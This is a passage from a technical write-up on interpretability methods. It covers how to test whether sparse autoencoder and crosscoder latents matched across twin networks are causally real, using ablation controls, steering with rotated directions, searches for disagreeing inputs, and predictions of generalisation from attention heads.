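Li ran ablation tests on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different seeds on the same image network, which gives a baseline for comparing different networks. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of 2,560 matched pairs of latents passed. When the matches were shuffled, none of 4,608 pairs passed. In the 12% setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with decoder and encoder cosines both above 0.7 failed. Splitting, where one latent in the first SAE corresponds to several in the second, explains few of the failures in that setting, since using a weighted sum of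 the second SAE's latents raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345.

A cheaper check compares what the two latents contribute at the layer where they act. The error at that layer is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of activities, and $r$ is the ratio of the lengths of those lists. If the activities are equally large and both cosines are 0.9, the error is 0.38, so the pair fails even though each cosine looks good. This rule wrongly predicted the result of the full test for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting on the first set of test images. One persistent exception had an error of 0.178 at the layer and 0.451 at the output, so later layers can amplify a small difference.

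For twins, the researcher can apply the full test to the next-token log-probabilities, which need no rotation because both networks predict the same tokens. The less compute-intensive check does need a rotation to compute $c$. Both tests also need the same-network baseline.

### A match that never fires

Matching by direction can pair a feature with a latent that doesn't respond to it. An informal forum post from July 2026, *I Ran a Causal Test on Sparse Autoencoders*, reports this for 17 of 22 features in a toy model. The details are in a single-author preprint by Bal (2026), *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*.

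Bal trained a single small network, which was not a transformer, to compress 32 planted features into 8 dimensions and reconstruct them. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the 8-dimensional activations, found the latent closest in direction to each of the 22 features, and tested it by ablation and steering. A latent was "causally inert" if it never fired when its feature was present, so removing it had no effect. In a deliberately weak SAE, 17 of the 22 matches were causally inert, compared with 2 of the 22 in the best SAE.

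The 17 failures probably include many poor matches. The preprint describes them as 77% of the features that passed a cosine threshold of 0.90, but the post describes tests on every represented feature and singles out one failure for its high cosine of 0.92. In Bal's comparison of TopK SAEs, only the best setting matched all 22 features at the 0.90 threshold, and the others averaged 53% or less. The 2 failures in the best SAE are more informative because every feature there had a close match.

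Some of the failures occur because absolute cosine similarity treats opposite directions as identical. Suppose the network stores one feature along (1, 0) and another along (−1, 0), which works if they rarely occur together. A latent along (1, 0) has an absolute cosine of 1 with both, but when the second feature is present, the latent's input is negative and ReLU sets its activity to zero. Keeping the sign exposes the false match, since the latent's cosine with the second feature is −1. Matching by activity also avoids the problem, because a latent that is inactive when a feature is present will not correlate positively with it.

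Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 with 83 hand-written concepts. Only seven had a close match, and one of those matches was inert. With so few matches, the true rate of inert ones could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%.

### Removing an exclusive latent

Any large change to the activations can raise the loss, so a rise in loss after removing an exclusive latent is weak evidence that the feature matters. The researcher needs a control of equal magnitude, such as subtracting a vector of the same length in a random direction at the same tokens. However, a random direction may have no effect on the later layers, or it may take the activations outside their usual range.

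A fairer comparison is between removing an exclusive latent and removing other latents that fire about as often and make contributions of similar length. If removing the exclusive latent has a larger effect than removing any of 99 such controls, the p-value is 0.01.

The effect should also be specific to the behaviour in question. Suppose removing the latent raises the loss by 0.30 on deeply nested strings and by 0.10 on shallow ones, while the controls raise it by 0.12 and 0.08 on average. The latent's effect exceeds the controls' by 0.18 on deep strings and 0.02 on shallow ones, so 0.16 of the increase in loss is specific to deep strings.

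If the twins perform equally well, a specific effect in A means that B reaches the same answers without the feature. The next step would be to find what B uses instead. A null result means only that A doesn't need the latent by itself on the inputs tested.

In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* (ICML 2026), Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, with a copy fine-tuned on maths by reinforcement learning. They trained crosscoders on both models and selected the latents that scored high for exclusivity. These latents passed a "non-lexical" check of reproducibility across seeds, which presumably excluded latents tied to particular words. But when they compared removing these latents with a random control of equal magnitude on 100 pairs, they found no detectable effect specific to the maths task.

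They also ran two controls that used only the original model. In the first, both sides of the crosscoder received identical activations, and none of the 12 crosscoders learned an exclusive latent. In the second, the two sides received activations from separate halves of the data. This produced 50 to 200 times as many exclusive latents as the comparison with the fine-tuned model, and those latents were about as stable across seeds.

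The second control shows that latents can be exclusive and reproducible even when both sides come from one network. The two sides hold activations from unrelated tokens, so shared latents are of little use for reconstructing them. A coding error that shifted one network's activations by a token could cause the same problem with twins. The first control is easier to pass, because a shared latent always fits identical activations equally well on both sides. It doesn't test how a crosscoder handles features that differ slightly in strength or timing.

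The null result on ablation is less conclusive. If each trial recorded only whether an answer was right, ablating a latent could make five of 100 answers wrong that were right under the control, correct none, and still give a p-value of 0.06 in a two-sided sign test. For a continuous measure such as loss, 100 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes nearly 800 pairs, and with small transformers there is little reason to stop at 100. The study is good evidence that exclusivity and stability aren't enough to establish a causal role, but it doesn't rule out small effects, or effects that appear only after removing several latents together.

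Exclusive latents can affect behaviour in other cases. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) report a compact set of latents that reinforcement learning added to Qwen2.5-3B and that mediate its ability to call external tools. Their crosscoders reserved some latents for each model, which may account for some of the contrast, but the behaviours also differ. A tool call has a fixed format that a single feature could plausibly trigger, while solving a maths problem draws on many skills.

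Both studies compared models whose behaviour is known to differ. Two models trained on the same task may behave differently only on unusual inputs, so an ablation that has no effect on ordinary inputs is worth repeating on unusual ones.

### Steering one twin with the other's direction

Ablation tests whether a network needs a feature, while steering tests whether adding the feature's direction produces the expected behaviour. The Procrustes rotation $R$ fitted earlier takes B's activations, written as rows, to A's, so the researcher can carry a direction from A to B by multiplying it by the transpose, $R^\top$. In the two-dimensional example, A's first feature lies along (1, 0) and B's along (0, 1). Multiplying (1, 0) by $R^\top$ correctly gives (0, 1), but multiplying it by $R$ gives (0, −1), which would suppress the feature instead of adding it.

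The outcome measure should also have a sign. Suppose B gives "invalid" a probability of 0.5 before steering. Raising it to 0.9 or lowering it to 0.1 gives the same KL divergence from the original output, 0.51, but the change in the log-probability of "invalid" is positive in the first case and negative in the second. The researcher should measure this change at several steering strengths, because a weak vector may do nothing and a very strong one may disrupt the network regardless of its direction.

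If the direction carried over from A works about as well in B as B's own, and better than a random vector of the same length, then B's later layers respond to that direction much as A's do. This supports a match between two shared latents, but it does not show that B uses the direction on ordinary inputs. In Bal's toy model, a latent that never fired for a feature could still steer the network on that feature, once Bal allowed for the sign.

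If the direction has no effect in B, the rotation may be the problem. The researcher can test this by rotating the directions of several closely matched latents that do steer A. If those also fail to steer B, the null result isn't evidence about the latent of interest. McCann's steering experiments don't show how well this works, because they used unrotated vectors.

Exclusive latents pose a more basic problem. If nothing in B varies with A's exclusive feature, the data don't determine where $R^\top$ sends the feature's direction, so the researcher would expect a null result and learn little from it. She can check for this by fitting $R$ separately on two halves of the inputs and taking the cosine between the two resulting directions in B. A cosine near 1 means the data determine the direction well, though possibly because B has a related feature. If the cosine is low, ablation in A is a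 better test than steering in B.

### Searching for inputs on which the twins disagree

Two models that agree throughout the training range may still follow different rules outside it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that chooses grammatical gender. The model might use a person's profession as a proxy for gender, or it might represent gender directly. Both explanations can be reproducible, so the only way to decide between them is to test the model on new inputs for which they predict different outputs.

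A researcher can search short bracket strings exhaustively, since there are 5,460 of even length up to 12 and a small transformer can process all of them in moments. For longer inputs, the researcher can use the internal difference to guide the search, starting with strings on which an exclusive latent fires, changing one symbol at a time, and keeping the changes that increase the KL divergence between the twins' outputs.

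An input on which the twins disagree shows that they behave differently, but not that an exclusive latent is the reason. Suppose A has an exclusive latent for strings in which a bracket closes too early, and A rejects `)(` while B accepts it. If removing the latent makes A accept the string but the matched controls do not, the latent is part of the cause. If A still rejects the string, the latent may be irrelevant, or A may have another mechanism for rejecting it.

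If the two networks agree on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, their true rate of disagreement is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for inputs chosen the same way. Networks that differ only on strings nested more than 15 deep could pass a much larger random test, because such strings are rare.

### Predicting generalisation from internal differences

If an internal difference matters outside the training range, we should be able to use it to predict how a network generalises before running the network on the new inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on the 270 bracket classifiers described earlier, which could follow either the Nested or the Equal-Count rule. They used attention patterns, not dictionary latents, and measured them only on familiar strings.

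Each network gives its answer at the end-of-string marker. A symbol is a violation if the string up to and including it has more closing brackets than opening ones. In `())(`, only the third symbol is a violation. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues call an attention head hierarchical if, from the end marker, it attends more to every violation than to any other symbol, or less to every violation than to any other symbol. The head must do so on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other symbols.

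Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, as Nested does. However, only 68% of the networks that rejected most of these strings had a hierarchical head. The one-layer networks never learned Nested and had no hierarchical heads.

A network's design also affects its rule, so the researchers compared the head with a prediction from depth, width and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small). They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen Nested network above a randomly chosen network that follows another rule, with 0.5 as the level of guessing:

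| Information used | Random held-out networks | Held-out combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Design settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Design was the best predictor when the training examples included networks with the same settings, so it may explain much of the head's success in the first column. In the second column, design was almost useless, but the head still had some predictive value.

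A second experiment is more relevant to models that share a design. It used 79 six-layer transformers that differed essentially only in their seeds. They learned to turn English statements into questions. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb was also the one in the main clause, so a rule based on word order and a rule based on grammar gave the same question. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". A network that follows the grammar moves "does" to the front, while one that follows word order moves "doesn't".

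Li, Kaufmann and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that attend to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences. They found one in 59 of the 79 networks. Of the networks with such a head, 76% followed the grammar on unfamiliar sentences, and these made up 85% of all the networks that did. These figures imply that about 45 of the 59 networks with the head followed the grammar, compared with 8 of the 20 without it. Knowing whether a network has the head therefore helps predict whether it follows the grammar, but there are many exceptions. When they grouped the networks by their overall pattern of answers instead, the score was 0.76. For twins that follow different rules, checking for the head would identify the one that follows the grammar about three times in four, counting ties as half.

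### When the predictor is not the cause

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues then made every head in the bracket classifiers attend equally to all earlier symbols, which removes the attention patterns the researchers had used for prediction. Networks with hierarchical heads that always attend to violations became worse at following Nested. Networks whose hierarchical heads attend to violations only when the string ends with more closed than opened brackets became better at following it, so their attention had been reducing how well they followed the rule it predicted. Removing one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

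The second type was far more common. The researchers suggest that these heads are a side effect of learning Nested, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. The malfunction explanation has some support, because a quarter of the heads that were of this type on familiar strings consistently attended to violations on unfamiliar ones. In the question task, removing the predictive heads had an average effect of less than one percentage point.

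The effect also depended on the inputs. Equalising the attention lowered the bracket networks' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it substantially changed their answers to unfamiliar strings. The correlation between the two effects across networks was only 0.24. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar strings but not on others. Researchers who tested the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that attention patterns hardly matter.

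An internal difference can predict behaviour without causing it, so an ablation that has no effect does not refute the prediction. But showing that a latent predicts behaviour requires many networks. If there are only two twin networks and they follow different rules, every latent found in only one of them correlates perfectly with that difference. Even with ten networks, five following each rule, a latent that appears in each network with a 50% chance has a 1 in 512 chance of separating the rules perfectly. Among 4,000 latents unrelated to the rules, about eight would do so. With 20 networks, the expected number falls below 0.01. A researcher with fewer networks can choose a latent, write down which rule it predicts, and then train new twins to test the prediction.
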